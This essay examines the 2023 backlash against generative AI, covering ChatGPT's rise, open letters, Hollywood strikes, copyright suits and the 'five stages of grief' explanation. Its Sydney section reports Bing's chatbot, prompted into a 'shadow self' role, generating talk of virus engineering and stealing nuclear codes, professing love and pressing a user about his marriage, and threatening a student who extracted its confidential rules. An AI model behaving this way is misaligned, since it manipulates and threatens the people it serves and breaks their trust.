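# The 2023 backlash against AI: what the public and elites thought, why, and whether it was denial, anger or bargaining

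## From ChatGPT's release to the end of 2023

The 2023 backlash against AI was the criticism, protest, legal action and calls for restriction aimed at generative AI from late 2022 through the end of 2023. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code. Image generators had already angered illustrators during 2022, but the backlash spread more widely after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. Over the next thirteen months, some schools banned ChatGPT, Hollywood writers and actors went on strike, novelists sued, several of the field's founders warned of catastrophe, and governments began to draft rules. Commentators still disagree about why so many people turned against a technology that was also widely used.

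### What ChatGPT was, and why it spread

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which engineers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a document, an LLM produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. OpenAI said the web-scale training data for GPT-4, a later model, included right and wrong solutions to maths problems, good and bad reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. After this training alone, a model may continue a question with text that doesn't help the person who asked it.

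OpenAI therefore added a second round of training. As OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch, trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. Engineers used the rankings to build a scoring model and tuned the chatbot towards replies that scored well. ChatGPT could converse, write and answer questions, but OpenAI admitted in the same post that it sometimes gave plausible, wrong answers, and that the second round of training had no source of truth to check them against.

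Little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of the people who made it, and they were as puzzled by its success as anyone. Software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Heaven that standard tests showed no great difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models. But ChatGPT was easier to access. People had used the earlier versions through a programming interface, and OpenAI had never pitched them to the public. ChatGPT was a free web page with a box to type in, and its makers had tuned it for dialogue, so a user who got a poor answer could complain and try again.

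OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and widely read blogger, recalled a Forbes report that the company had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 and changed its mind only in November. Willison (2023) quoted another account, in which staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users in five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Later estimates support the scale of that figure. Halpern (2023) wrote in December, in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, that the number had nearly doubled.

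ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed who could use an LLM much more than what an LLM could do. Specialists had watched the ability develop over several years, while nearly everyone else encountered it within a few weeks. Any explanation of the backlash has to account for the fact that the public first became alarmed after being introduced to the technology, without any sudden advance in it.

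The early complaints were modest and focused on cheating and copyright. New York City's schools chancellor, David Banks, banned ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, calling it "knee-jerk".

### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, opened a preview of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so the first testers were using the model weeks before OpenAI released it. Testers found that they could get the chatbot to reveal Microsoft's code name for it, Sydney, and to behave in an erratic and sometimes hostile way.

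Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to Bing's chatbot on the evening of 14 February, a week after declaring the new Bing his favourite search engine. He described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) and published the transcript. He first asked about the chatbot's name and rules. Then he introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the psyche that a person hides, and asked the chatbot to answer as that self, as unfiltered as possible. Its reply listed wishes to be free, to break the rules and to be alive. When Roose pressed further, it generated a message about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, which a safety filter deleted at once. About an hour in, it generated a declaration of love for Roose, then repeatedly told him that his marriage was unhappy.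 When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

Roose did not think the chatbot had a mind. He knew that an LLM only predicts which words come next. He guessed that this one might have been drawing on science fiction in which a machine seduces a human, or that his own questions about dark fantasies might have made unhinged answers more likely, but he added that people may never know the exact reason. He also noted that the chatbot could write about hacking but could not hack anything. He still slept badly, and he stopped thinking that factual errors were the main problem with chatbots. He now worried that they would learn to influence people, and would sometimes persuade them to do harm.

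Microsoft gave a similar diagnosis, in milder language, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. It blamed sessions of fifteen or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and a tendency to reflect the questioner's tone. It told users that most of them would not run into this, and that 71 per cent had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. But Roose was far from alone. O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, reported for the Associated Press that a growing number of people were complaining of insults, and that the chatbot might compare users to Hitler if they crossed it. TIME's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) described another case. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, had extracted and published the chatbot's confidential rules, and it later generated a threat against him for publishing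 them. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Fortune (2023) found that within a week the chatbot was also declining questions about how it worked.

The episode had a large effect on the argument about AI, although it physically harmed nobody and might have counted as a bug in a product test. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a severe critic of AI alarm, treated Roose's column as a turning point in *2023*, her review of the year for Techdirt, after which news outlets competed to print the most frightening claim. Roose, who disagrees with her about a good deal, gave it similar weight in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. He called the column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write, and regretted that AI companies had reacted by making their chatbots dull. Both have professional reasons to think that journalism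 influences events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the subject did change in February, from students' use of chatbots to the effects chatbots might have on their users.

Even then, people were angry about different things. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the complaints he was hearing that month. Some people thought OpenAI was too secretive, but most of those who wrote to him thought it had been too open and had set off a race with Google. Some wanted Sydney restrained further, while others wanted it back. Some were angry that the public was mistaking a glorified autocomplete for an intelligence, and others that the public was not frightened enough. Aaronson was working at OpenAI at the time and wanted LLMs to stay in use, but his list is still useful because it includes most of the quarrels of the following months.

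### March to December 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March, and this time the model was clearly more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored near the bottom tenth. The company warned that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

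Two weeks later, an open letter was in the news. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. It is dated 22 March, and by 29 March Fortune (2023) had counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk.

May was the most crowded month:

- On 1 May came the news that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, had left Google; Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work.
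- On 2 May Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, with limits on AI among their demands. They stayed out until late September, and the actors struck from 14 July to 9 November.
- On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate AI.
- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement, with heads of leading AI companies among its signatories, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

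Governments responded in the autumn. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Halpern thought the American order read like a wish list. That is a little harsh, since it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but she was right that nobody had paused. A week after the order, OpenAI announced another set of products. The disputes over property also went to court. The Authors Guild and a group of well-known novelists sued OpenAI in September, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the last week of December.

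### The public and the elites

Most of the people in this sequence were elites, a small group with unusual influence over the debate: AI researchers, executives, politicians, officials, journalists and prominent intellectuals. The public is everyone else, and its opinions are known mainly from polls, the most comprehensive of which are American. Some occupations include both elites and members of the public. A famous novelist who joins a lawsuit is an elite, but an illustrator with no following is a member of the public even if her trade is at stake.

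Both elites and the public had mixed views of AI. Altman sold the technology while also warning about it. Musk signed the call for a pause and founded an AI company the same year. Disapproval and use also coexisted among ordinary users. In a survey of young people that Halpern cites, more than half considered it cheating to get a chatbot's help with schoolwork, and nearly half said they were likely to do it. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people approved.

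### Five explanations, and where they part

Commentators have offered five main accounts of why the backlash happened.

- People were grieving for a loss of human standing, and their reactions resembled the five stages that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in the dying: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance.
- Opponents were defending their livelihoods, along with the writing and pictures that AI companies had used without permission or payment.
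- Critics were correcting hype, because AI could do and understand much less than its makers claimed.
- The alarm was warranted, because the technology was dangerous and might even carry an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.
- The fear was a panic, which journalists, campaigners and AI companies spread because each had something to gain from it.

Several of these explanations can apply to one person. An illustrator may be grieving, losing money and right about the software's faults. But the explanations lead to different expectations about the backlash as a whole, and evidence from 2023 and the years since bears on them.

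If journalists and campaigners manufactured the fear of AI, worry should have jumped after the big stories of February to May 2023. Sydney and the open letters could at most have sped up the rise if worry had already been climbing for years.

A second test is whether people would stop objecting if their concerns were met. A screenwriter who fears for her job should be satisfied by a good enough contract, and a critic of unreliable software should soften as the software improves. These concerns don't easily explain why some people would still object however well AI worked and whoever got paid. Grief might explain it, but so might an ordinary moral conviction that some things should be left to human beings.

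Calling a sceptic "in denial" assumes that the sceptic was wrong about what AI could do. Whether that is true depends on exactly what the sceptic doubted and what LLMs have since proved able to do. The complaint in 2023 that ChatGPT invented facts was true, and OpenAI agreed with it. The prediction that no such system would ever reason well is a different claim and has held up differently.

It is also unclear whether elites taught the public to worry or whether reporters and senators were responding to a worry that was already there. The order of events does not settle this. Sydney came before the pause letter, but tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT for themselves before either.

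Finally, the accounts imply different futures for the hostility. If it was grief, it should end in acceptance. If it was panic, it should fade when the disaster doesn't happen, and if it was anger at hype, it should fade as performance catches up with the claims. But workers have reason to keep objecting as long as their jobs are at risk, and if the alarm was warranted, it should have grown as the systems became more powerful.

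## The view that the backlash was grief

People who explain the backlash as grief usually borrow Kübler-Ross's five stages. Some apply the stages to themselves, while others apply them to their opponents. The most developed attempt is *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, a 2024 essay by Benjamin Bratton in the magazine Noema. Bratton is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and directs a research programme at the institute that publishes Noema.

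Bratton was looking back mostly on 2023, and he opened with a ceremony at an OpenAI retreat. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy of "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that does not act on human values. At the end of 2023, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published a book that one newspaper called a plea to keep humanity at the centre of the technology. Bratton took both as signs of how people react when a machine upsets their picture of themselves.

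### Copernican traumas

Bratton's argument starts from Sigmund Freud, who called a discovery "Copernican" when it pushed humans out of a privileged place. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin put humans among the animals. Freud counted his own psychoanalysis, according to which people are not fully in charge of their own minds, as the third such discovery. He described the response to these discoveries as trauma. Bratton added neuroscience and biotechnology to the list, and then AI, which in his view shows that intelligence is not what it feels like from the inside and is not unique to humans. He reasoned that trauma brings grief, and that the death of a belief can be as painful as the death of a person.

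On this account, people are mourning a lost belief, whether or not they lose a job. Even an illustrator who could retire on a full pension would mourn it. Bratton did not hold this view strictly, since he also attributed the reactions to AI's effects on politics, religion and the division of labour.

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, a short comment on the essay, Stephen Downes (2024) agreed completely that AI belongs on Freud's list but objected to the word "trauma", preferring "revolution". The distinction matters because if one person can take in the discovery calmly while another is hurt by it, the step from discovery to grief needs some evidence. Bratton offered only the remark that grief after trauma is normal.

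### Five kinds of reaction

Bratton warned that his stages come in no order. He called the scheme "mere typology" and said it was not a psychological diagnosis. He added that real people do not stay inside the categories, and that each category has some truth and some self-deception in it.

Bratton classed as denial the claims that AI is all hype, is just statistics or glorified autocomplete, has no emotions and cannot write a good song. He named three types of denial: phenomenological, political and procedural. The first builds on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that intelligence depends on living in the world through a body. Bratton complained that these critics compare a machine with human experience and count every difference as proof of how unintelligent the machine is, though people who point out that AI cannot write a great opera usually cannot write one either.

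According to Bratton, political deniers call AI unreal because capitalist companies make it, and saying so signals which side they are on. This is how a critic can claim in one sentence that AI is not real and that somebody must stop it. Bratton never defined procedural deniers, but he seems to have meant researchers who bet against particular methods, above all deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and produced LLMs. His example was Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic whom he accused of changing his objection whenever events made the last one obsolete. But Bratton thought it reasonable to begin by doubting anything that looks unprecedented, and he credited precise refutations of earlier approaches with moving the field from hand-written logical rules to deep learning.

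Anger covers the claims that AI threatens humanity, that people must resist it, sometimes violently, and that some human spark needs defending. Bratton thought this anger was often less about what AI does than about what it means. He found it across politics, writing that the religious right defends the soul with arguments it has already used against evolution and in vitro fertilisation, while the left and the centre have their own versions of the spark. When a crowd in San Francisco set fire to a driverless car at Lunar New Year, he saw people following a script from the 2010s, when the enemy was Google. He granted that there were many reasons to be wary of AI as companies now build and use it, but did not list them. His account of anger also leaves out copyright and the Hollywood strikes, which is a serious gap because those disputes produced much of the organised opposition of 2023.

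Bargaining is his broadest category and his most provocative. It takes in AI ethics, legislation, citizens' assemblies, institutes for "human-centred" AI, and alignment, the technical and philosophical effort to make AI systems act on human values. The pause letter, the American executive order and the Bletchley declaration would all belong here. He had several reasons for thinking that such efforts promise too much:

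- Governments can regulate a new digital tool. If AI is more like the arrival of the first computers, or a new phase in the evolution of intelligence, he thought that taming it through policy was at best an aspiration.
- States could control nuclear weapons by treaty because everyone understood what the weapons did. Nobody yet understands what AI will do, so well-meant rules will have unintended effects, some of them bad.
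- A state that controls AI companies today does not thereby control AI in the long run.
- Alignment assumes that human values are universal and that researchers can discover them by asking people. Bratton doubted both.

He was scathing about hearings in Congress, where he thought politicians were taking AI seriously for the cameras, perhaps to convince themselves that they were in charge. But he conceded that AI ethics contains some sensible ideas as well as senseless ones, and that policy might succeed in the short term.

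Bratton saw depression in two groups. One is the "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He suspected that this idea flatters people in the industry, because anyone in charge of a technology that could end humanity must be important. He also noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford had studied low-probability catastrophes, and that later enthusiasts had dropped the "low probability". He wrote that despair would be rational if the future were already fixed, but that it is not rational to believe this. The other group is an establishment of universities, lawyers, officials and serious magazines. In his telling, its members are gloomy because AI threatens their customary right to explain society to everyone else.

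People who reach acceptance take comfort in the idea that AI was inevitable. They reason that once the world had digital computers, some knowledge of how brains work, a great deal of text and cheap hardware, somebody was going to build something like an LLM, so nobody needs to feel guilty about it. Bratton was clearly drawn to this account, but he asked whether such acceptance was really acquiescence, and he ranked it no higher than the other four stages.

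Bratton instead recommended what he called "non-grief". Its main lesson is that today's AI is certainly not the AI to come, so people should not treat its present form as destiny. He drew on the physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker, who regards technology as part of biological evolution, and on the scientist James Lovelock. In his last book, written when he knew he was dying, Lovelock calmly foresaw intelligence passing to non-biological forms. Bratton called this prospect the happiest news possible and said he did not feel grief. He did not conclude that humans are irrelevant or replaceable.

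### Other people's stages

Headline writers often used the five stages of grief long before ChatGPT. In 2012, MinnPost found articles that applied them to conservatives and to ice-hockey fans. In management, the same sequence is called the Kübler-Ross change curve. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) applies a version of it to AI, in which users start in shock or denial, move on to bargaining or frustration once "resistance becomes futile", and come to accept the technology with time and training.

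The examples from 2023 are minor. A February blog post, *Five Phases of AI Grief*, applied the idea to the hype of those weeks. In July a language teacher published *AI, ChatGPT, and 7 stages of teacher grief*, a list of her thoughts from the previous six months. She wondered whether a chatbot could replace a teacher, but her anger was mostly about workload, and she wanted a raise. She already spent at least a quarter of her time and energy policing phones, and now she would also have to work out which homework a machine had written. Her last stage was an "uncomfortable acceptance", because AI was here to stay whatever she felt about it.

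James Geller (2024), in *Teaching computing and experiencing grief in the year 1 AC (after ChatGPT)*, described his teaching at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in autumn 2023. He remembered his engineering professors in 1974, who insisted that the slide rule was faster than the new pocket calculators and got angry when students asked to use calculators in exams. His own denial was brief. He told himself that ChatGPT could not know a specialised database language well enough to do the homework he set. Then he gave it an assignment and got an almost correct answer in seconds and a perfect one a few minutes later. He urged fellow teachers to skip the first four stages of grief and go straight to acceptance. This would be strange advice for someone in mourning, but it makes sense if "denial" only means misjudging what software can do.

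Kristi Girdharry, who directs the writing centre at Babson College, wrote about her experience in Inside Higher Ed a little over two years after ChatGPT's release. She remembered that some colleagues dismissed it as fancy autocomplete until the polished essays arrived. They then became angry with students, the technology industry, and with themselves for setting such predictable assignments. Her own low point was a fear that students would stop using writing to find out what they think.

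In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik (2026) described in November 2026 how he had gone through the stages himself. At first he thought AI might be no more than a glorified search engine. He became angry when it filled legal briefs with invented cases and student essays with machine prose. As the errors grew rarer, he settled on a division of labour in which humans would imagine and AI would execute. He gave that up after his chatbot proposed a national care corps and new "care districts" in disused offices and malls, and turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. He began to feel sad that nothing would distinguish human thinking from a machine's, and that human thinking would be needed less every day.

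Rodrik's sadness sounds like the loss that Bratton described. The earlier stages are less convincing as grief, because each followed a change in the technology. He dismissed AI when it seemed weak, resented it when it made mistakes and began to bargain when it improved. Someone who had no feelings about human uniqueness and only followed the evidence might have held the same opinions in the same order.

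Three programmers who discussed the stages of grief online also fitted them badly. Simon Willison said he had gone through shock, denial, anger at companies that trained models on people's creative work, depression and acceptance. He soon added that he had not felt the anger himself, because he had been giving his code away for twenty years. Matt Campbell had not felt it either, and felt a little guilty about that. Glyph could not reach acceptance, because he expected AI in its current form to go away.

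By 2026 writers were using the stages of grief to advise managers. Mehmet and Khusainova (2026), in *Use the five stages of grief to guide academic staff*, proposed a remedy for each stage, such as relaxed conversations about how students use AI for staff in denial, and a competition to redesign assessments for angry staff. The advice is humane and includes taking worries about workload and exam integrity seriously and writing them down, but it still treats acceptance as the goal for everyone. Shadi Mohamed, in *Of the five stages of AI grief, some managers are stuck*, applied the stages to managers themselves, while insisting that acceptance is not surrender. Patheos' *Five Stages of AI Grief*, a post for university teachers, ends by telling them to accept that the technology is here to stay.

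Some writers speak of grief but put little or no weight on stages. Suzy Welch, in *How to Deal With “AI Grief”*, wrote that her business students wondered whether their expensively educated brains were special after all. Brad Wolfe (2026), in *I run an organization dedicated to collective grieving*, described people at work mourning lost expertise, trust and career identity, largely without talking about it. Brad Frost, in *Grief in the AI Age*, said AI had caused a real grief response in many people, including himself.

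This testimony deserves some weight, because people who say they are grieving are usually the best judges of whether they are, and several describe the same loss, the sense that their trained minds were special. But nearly all of them write, teach or program for a living, and most were describing 2024 or later, so their accounts are weak evidence about why the wider public disliked AI in 2023.

### What research on bereavement found

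Kübler-Ross based her stages on interviews with people who were dying, not with mourners, as Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021) point out in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*. Others took the stages as a guide to bereavement. In a late book with David Kessler, she wrote that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief", but many people still believed they were. Avis and her colleagues cite a survey in which 30 per cent of the public thought it definitely true that grief moves through predictable stages from denial to acceptance, and another 38 per cent thought it probably true. Only 8 per cent of mental health professionals thought it definitely true.

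Maciejewski, Zhang, Block and colleagues (2007) ran the first proper test of the sequence in *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*, which followed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut. Interviewers rated their disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance between one and 24 months after the death. Contrary to the theory, disbelief was not the dominant response at the start. Acceptance was the most common response throughout, and yearning, which is not one of Kübler-Ross's five stages, was the strongest negative feeling.

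An order appeared only when the researchers rescaled the ratings to compare when each feeling peaked, regardless of its strength. Disbelief then peaked at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance rose throughout. Harvard's news report, *Adjusting to death of a loved one* (2007), presented this as confirmation of the stage theory, but included a caution from Holly Prigerson, one of the researchers, that not everyone follows the exact sequence.

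Even the rescaled result does not show that any single mourner went from yearning to anger to depression. Pallimed's *Good Grief* (2007), a post on a palliative-care blog, explained that the interviews fell into three periods: up to six months after the death, six to 12 months, and 12 to 24. The one-month gaps between peaks therefore probably come from comparing different people. The researchers also did not measure bargaining, so their study gives no support to the category in which Bratton put nearly all of AI policy.

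A later study of 614 bereaved young adults, *An examination of stage theory of grief* (2010), found only limited support for the stages. Distress tended to rise again as the second anniversary of the death approached. How far people had made sense of their loss predicted their feelings much better than how long ago it had happened. Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017), in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals*, reviewed the field and concluded that everyone should discard the stage theory. They found no sound evidence for it and thought it could harm mourners who believe they should go through the stages but don't. *Grief and grief support needs in Canada* names some models researchers now prefer, including one by Stroebe and Schut in which mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life.

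These findings count against expecting opponents of AI to move through anger and bargaining to acceptance on the grounds that mourners do. This criticism doesn't apply to Bratton, who gave up the idea that the responses come in order. But if the five responses are not a reliable sign of mourning even after a death, finding them in an argument about technology is poor evidence that anyone is mourning. A company that is being sued may also deny the claim, get angry, negotiate, lose heart and finally pay, without grieving. The finding about making sense of a loss fits Bratton's view better, because non-grief is an attempt to make sense of AI. However, all these studies were about the deaths of people, and losing a belief may be quite different.

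### A label for every response

In Bratton's scheme, doubting AI is denial, protesting against it is anger, wanting a law is bargaining, expecting disaster is depression, and giving in is acceptance. It is hard to think of a critic whose behaviour would count against the theory. The same problem arises in grief counselling. When Ruth Davis Konigsberg published a book attacking the five stages, The Christian Century joked that some pastors and therapists were reacting with denial, anger, bargaining and the rest. It also quoted Richard Shultz, an early critic of Kübler-Ross, who thought the stages survived partly because "it's easy to come up with examples that fit the theory."

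Bratton would probably answer that his scheme is a typology, not a hypothesis, and that it may still be useful without making predictions, as sorting library books by subject is. That is fair, but a typology only describes the backlash, and Bratton also wanted to explain it. He wrote that all the stages are responses to the breaking up of foundational beliefs, which is a causal claim that could be wrong. If it is right, people who care most about human uniqueness should be the most hostile to AI, other things being equal, and psychologists have run experiments on threatened uniqueness that bear on this. The ordered version, which Bratton rejected, could also be proved wrong, since it implies that hostility should have given way to acceptance in the years after 2023.

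### Causes and reasons

Even if grief did cause the backlash, that would not show that the critics were mistaken. A widow who is angry with the hospital may be grieving, and the hospital may also have been negligent. Her state of mind doesn't settle whether it was, so somebody has to check the medical records. Critics of AI can likewise object when someone answers their argument by naming their emotion.

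"Denial" is the most problematic of the terms, because using it assumes that the sceptic was wrong, and Bratton's list of typical denials mixes several kinds of claim. "AI cannot write a good song" is a claim about ability, and better software could prove it wrong. "AI has no emotions" may well be true. "AI is not really intelligent" depends partly on what the speaker means by intelligence. A person could believe the last two while fully accepting what LLMs can do.

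Bratton has a good reply to part of this. He said that every stage of grief expresses insight as well as apprehension, and he often argued with his opponents directly. For instance, some critics used the slogan that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. Bratton pointed out that they were describing something people deliberately made out of minerals, which is what "artificial" means. The strength of arguments like that one doesn't depend on whether the critics were grieving.

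He was less even-handed about motives. He suggested that people choose the reaction that best suits their earlier intellectual commitments or flatters them most. That could also be true of non-grief, the outlook of the research programme he directs. Such motives would not make either non-grief or his opponents' views wrong.

### Whether AI is like a terminal illness

Kübler-Ross's patients could not negotiate with their disease, so in her account bargaining looks sad and acceptance looks wise. Applying the stages to AI assumes that its outcome is fixed too. This is why Rodrik would not extend the comparison to acceptance, the last stage. He wrote that AI and its uses, unlike a terminal illness, are not outside human control, because companies, employers, professions and governments make decisions about them every day. He thought performance-enhancing drugs were a better comparison.

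Girdharry's essay uses the assumption in place of an argument. She treated Melanie Dusseau's call for writing teachers to resist AI with respect, but replied that she could not reverse the stages of grief she had already lived through. That may be true of her, but it gives Dusseau no reason to stop resisting. Geller's story has a similar weakness. The students in it bargained with their professors over calculators, and they won. They wanted the new machine, and bargaining was an ordinary way to change a rule.

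Bratton saw more of this problem than most people who have used the stages. He distrusted the comfort people take in inevitability, and he insisted that the AI of 2024 was not its final form. He argued against bargaining on the grounds that laws made now cannot steer the evolution of machine intelligence over generations. He may be right, but most of the people he called bargainers had more immediate aims. Hollywood's writers wanted limits on AI in their next contract, and the novelists who sued OpenAI objected to its use of books they had already written. A studio or a court could meet these demands without settling anything about the future of intelligence.

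## The view that opponents were defending their work

Many opponents of generative AI in 2023 saw the conflict as an ordinary dispute about work and property. They believed AI companies had copied their pictures and writing without asking, used the copies to build a product, and sold it to people who might otherwise have hired them. Portrait painters had also lost customers to the camera, but its inventors hadn't used their paintings to build it.

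### The illustrators' protest

The first large protest took place on ArtStation, a website where professional artists, especially in film and video games, show their portfolios. In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on its homepage. Members responded by uploading a red "no" sign to their portfolios, as PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) describes. Alexander Nanitchkov made the best-known version, which read "Say no to AI generated images". Within a week, members had posted the sign thousands of times and it dominated the site's trending page, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.

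ArtStation's members had a particular reason to be angry. Art directors used the site to find people to hire, and users of image generators had learned that adding "trending on ArtStation" to a request made the result look more polished. Epic Games, which owned the site, was unmoved at first. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* (2022) reported a spokesperson as saying that the rules did not prohibit members from using AI tools in work they shared.

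### Consent, credit and compensation

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued the image-generator companies Stability AI and Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. According to the summary of the complaint in Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they alleged that the companies had trained their models on billions of images taken from the internet without permission. They also objected to pictures that the software made "in the style" of a named artist. That objection is weaker in law, because copyright protects particular works and not a style, but it is closer to illustrators' fear that a client who can get a passable imitation in seconds may not commission the original artist.

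Authors soon made similar claims. Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June, and the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued OpenAI and Meta in July. The Authors Guild filed a larger suit in September. Ortiz told a Senate subcommittee in July that AI companies had taken artists' work without consent, credit or compensation. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) reports interviews with 20 creative professionals and sorts their expectations under the same three words. An AI company could meet all three demands and still sell an image generator, although it might have to charge more.

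### What the writers demanded and won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, made three demands about AI in its 2023 contract talks. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, rejected all three and offered "annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology". The WGA (2023) published the demands and the AMPTP's response on 1 May, and the writers went on strike the next day.

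| Demand, May 2023 | Contract, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI does not count as a writer, and its output does not count as literary material |
| AI output can't be source material | AI output does not count as source material |
| Nobody may train AI on scripts the contract covers | No ban, but the guild kept the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law |

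The rule about source material protected writers' pay. A screenwriter who adapts an existing story usually earns less, and gets a lesser credit, than one who invents it. Without the rule, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a rough story and then hired a writer to adapt it at the lower rate. The final contract also requires studios to tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

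Three days after the guild published its list, the AMPTP (2023), which represents the studios, replied that AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed more discussion. It said some writers wanted to use AI without losing credit, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI material. It also said the existing contract defined a writer as a person. This suggests that the first line of the table was a smaller concession than it might seem, since the studios already accepted that AI could not get a writing credit. The writers gained explicit rules for how studios could use AI in scripts and what they had to pay.

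The studios took more than three months to make a serious offer. According to 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer*, in August they proposed to disclose AI material and confirmed that AI was not a writer, but kept the right to use AI. The WGA (2023) called the whole counteroffer "neither nothing, nor nearly enough" and calculated that its remaining demands would cost Disney 0.088 per cent of its annual revenue. The two sides exchanged revised AI proposals on 16 and 17 August, according to the AMPTP (2023). They settled in late September, and 99 per cent of the writers who voted approved the deal.

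AI was one of many issues in the writers' strike, and most of the others concerned pay, staffing and streaming, so the strike would probably have happened without ChatGPT. But by including AI in their demands, writers treated it like their other working conditions, as something to negotiate over.

### What the actors won

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was most worried about digital replicas, computer copies of an actor's face, body or voice. It wanted studios to get an actor's informed consent and pay fairly for each use. When the actors went on strike in July, their chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and then use the scans forever. The AMPTP, which negotiates for the studios, said this was false. It said its proposal let a studio use a replica only in the film the actor was hired for, and required consent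 and further payment for any other use.

Under the November agreement, studios must get consent for a replica and give a reasonably specific description of how they plan to use it. If the replica performs scenes that a principal actor would otherwise have played, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked. For a synthetic performer who does not resemble any real person, the studio only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Some actors thought this left studios too much room to replace them, and only 78 per cent of those who voted approved the deal.

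Both strikes were bargaining in the ordinary sense, not the stage of grief. The unions stated their terms and stopped work, and the studios met some of their demands. The writers' guild has since had to enforce the settlement. In its magazine, Written By, it told members to refuse AI transcription of Zoom pitch meetings, because a transcript amounts to written work that the studio has not paid for.

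### The Luddites

Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, published *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, in the week the writers' strike ended. The Luddites were English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811. People now use "Luddite" as an insult for anyone who fears or can't use technology. Merchant argued that the original Luddites understood machines well, and that many worked with knitting frames every day. They objected to factory owners using machines to cut wages, hire untrained workers and sell shoddy cloth.

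The Luddites first asked Parliament to enforce or extend the rules that protected their trades. When it refused, they took up hammers, often breaking the frames of employers who paid below the customary rate and sparing those of employers who didn't. In one letter, they described their target as machinery "hurtful to Commonality". The government sent in troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The historian Eric Hobsbawm had read the story this way before Merchant, calling machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in 1952. Merchant added the comparison with AI, which gave artists and writers a more flattering view of the Luddites than their critics had in mind.

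The comparison with the Luddites suits the screenwriters well, since their contract lets them use AI on their own terms, but it suits the ArtStation protesters less well, because many of them did not want AI pictures on the site at all. The Luddites lost, and cloth became much cheaper, so later generations gained from the machines. But this did not help the knitters whose wages fell in 1812, and Merchant argued that someone had chosen to divide the gains that way.

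### Income, consent and meaning

Surveys of artists help to separate complaints about income from the others raised in the protests. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed 787 writers, illustrators and translators. Twenty-six per cent of the illustrators and 36 per cent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Many more expected to earn less in future.

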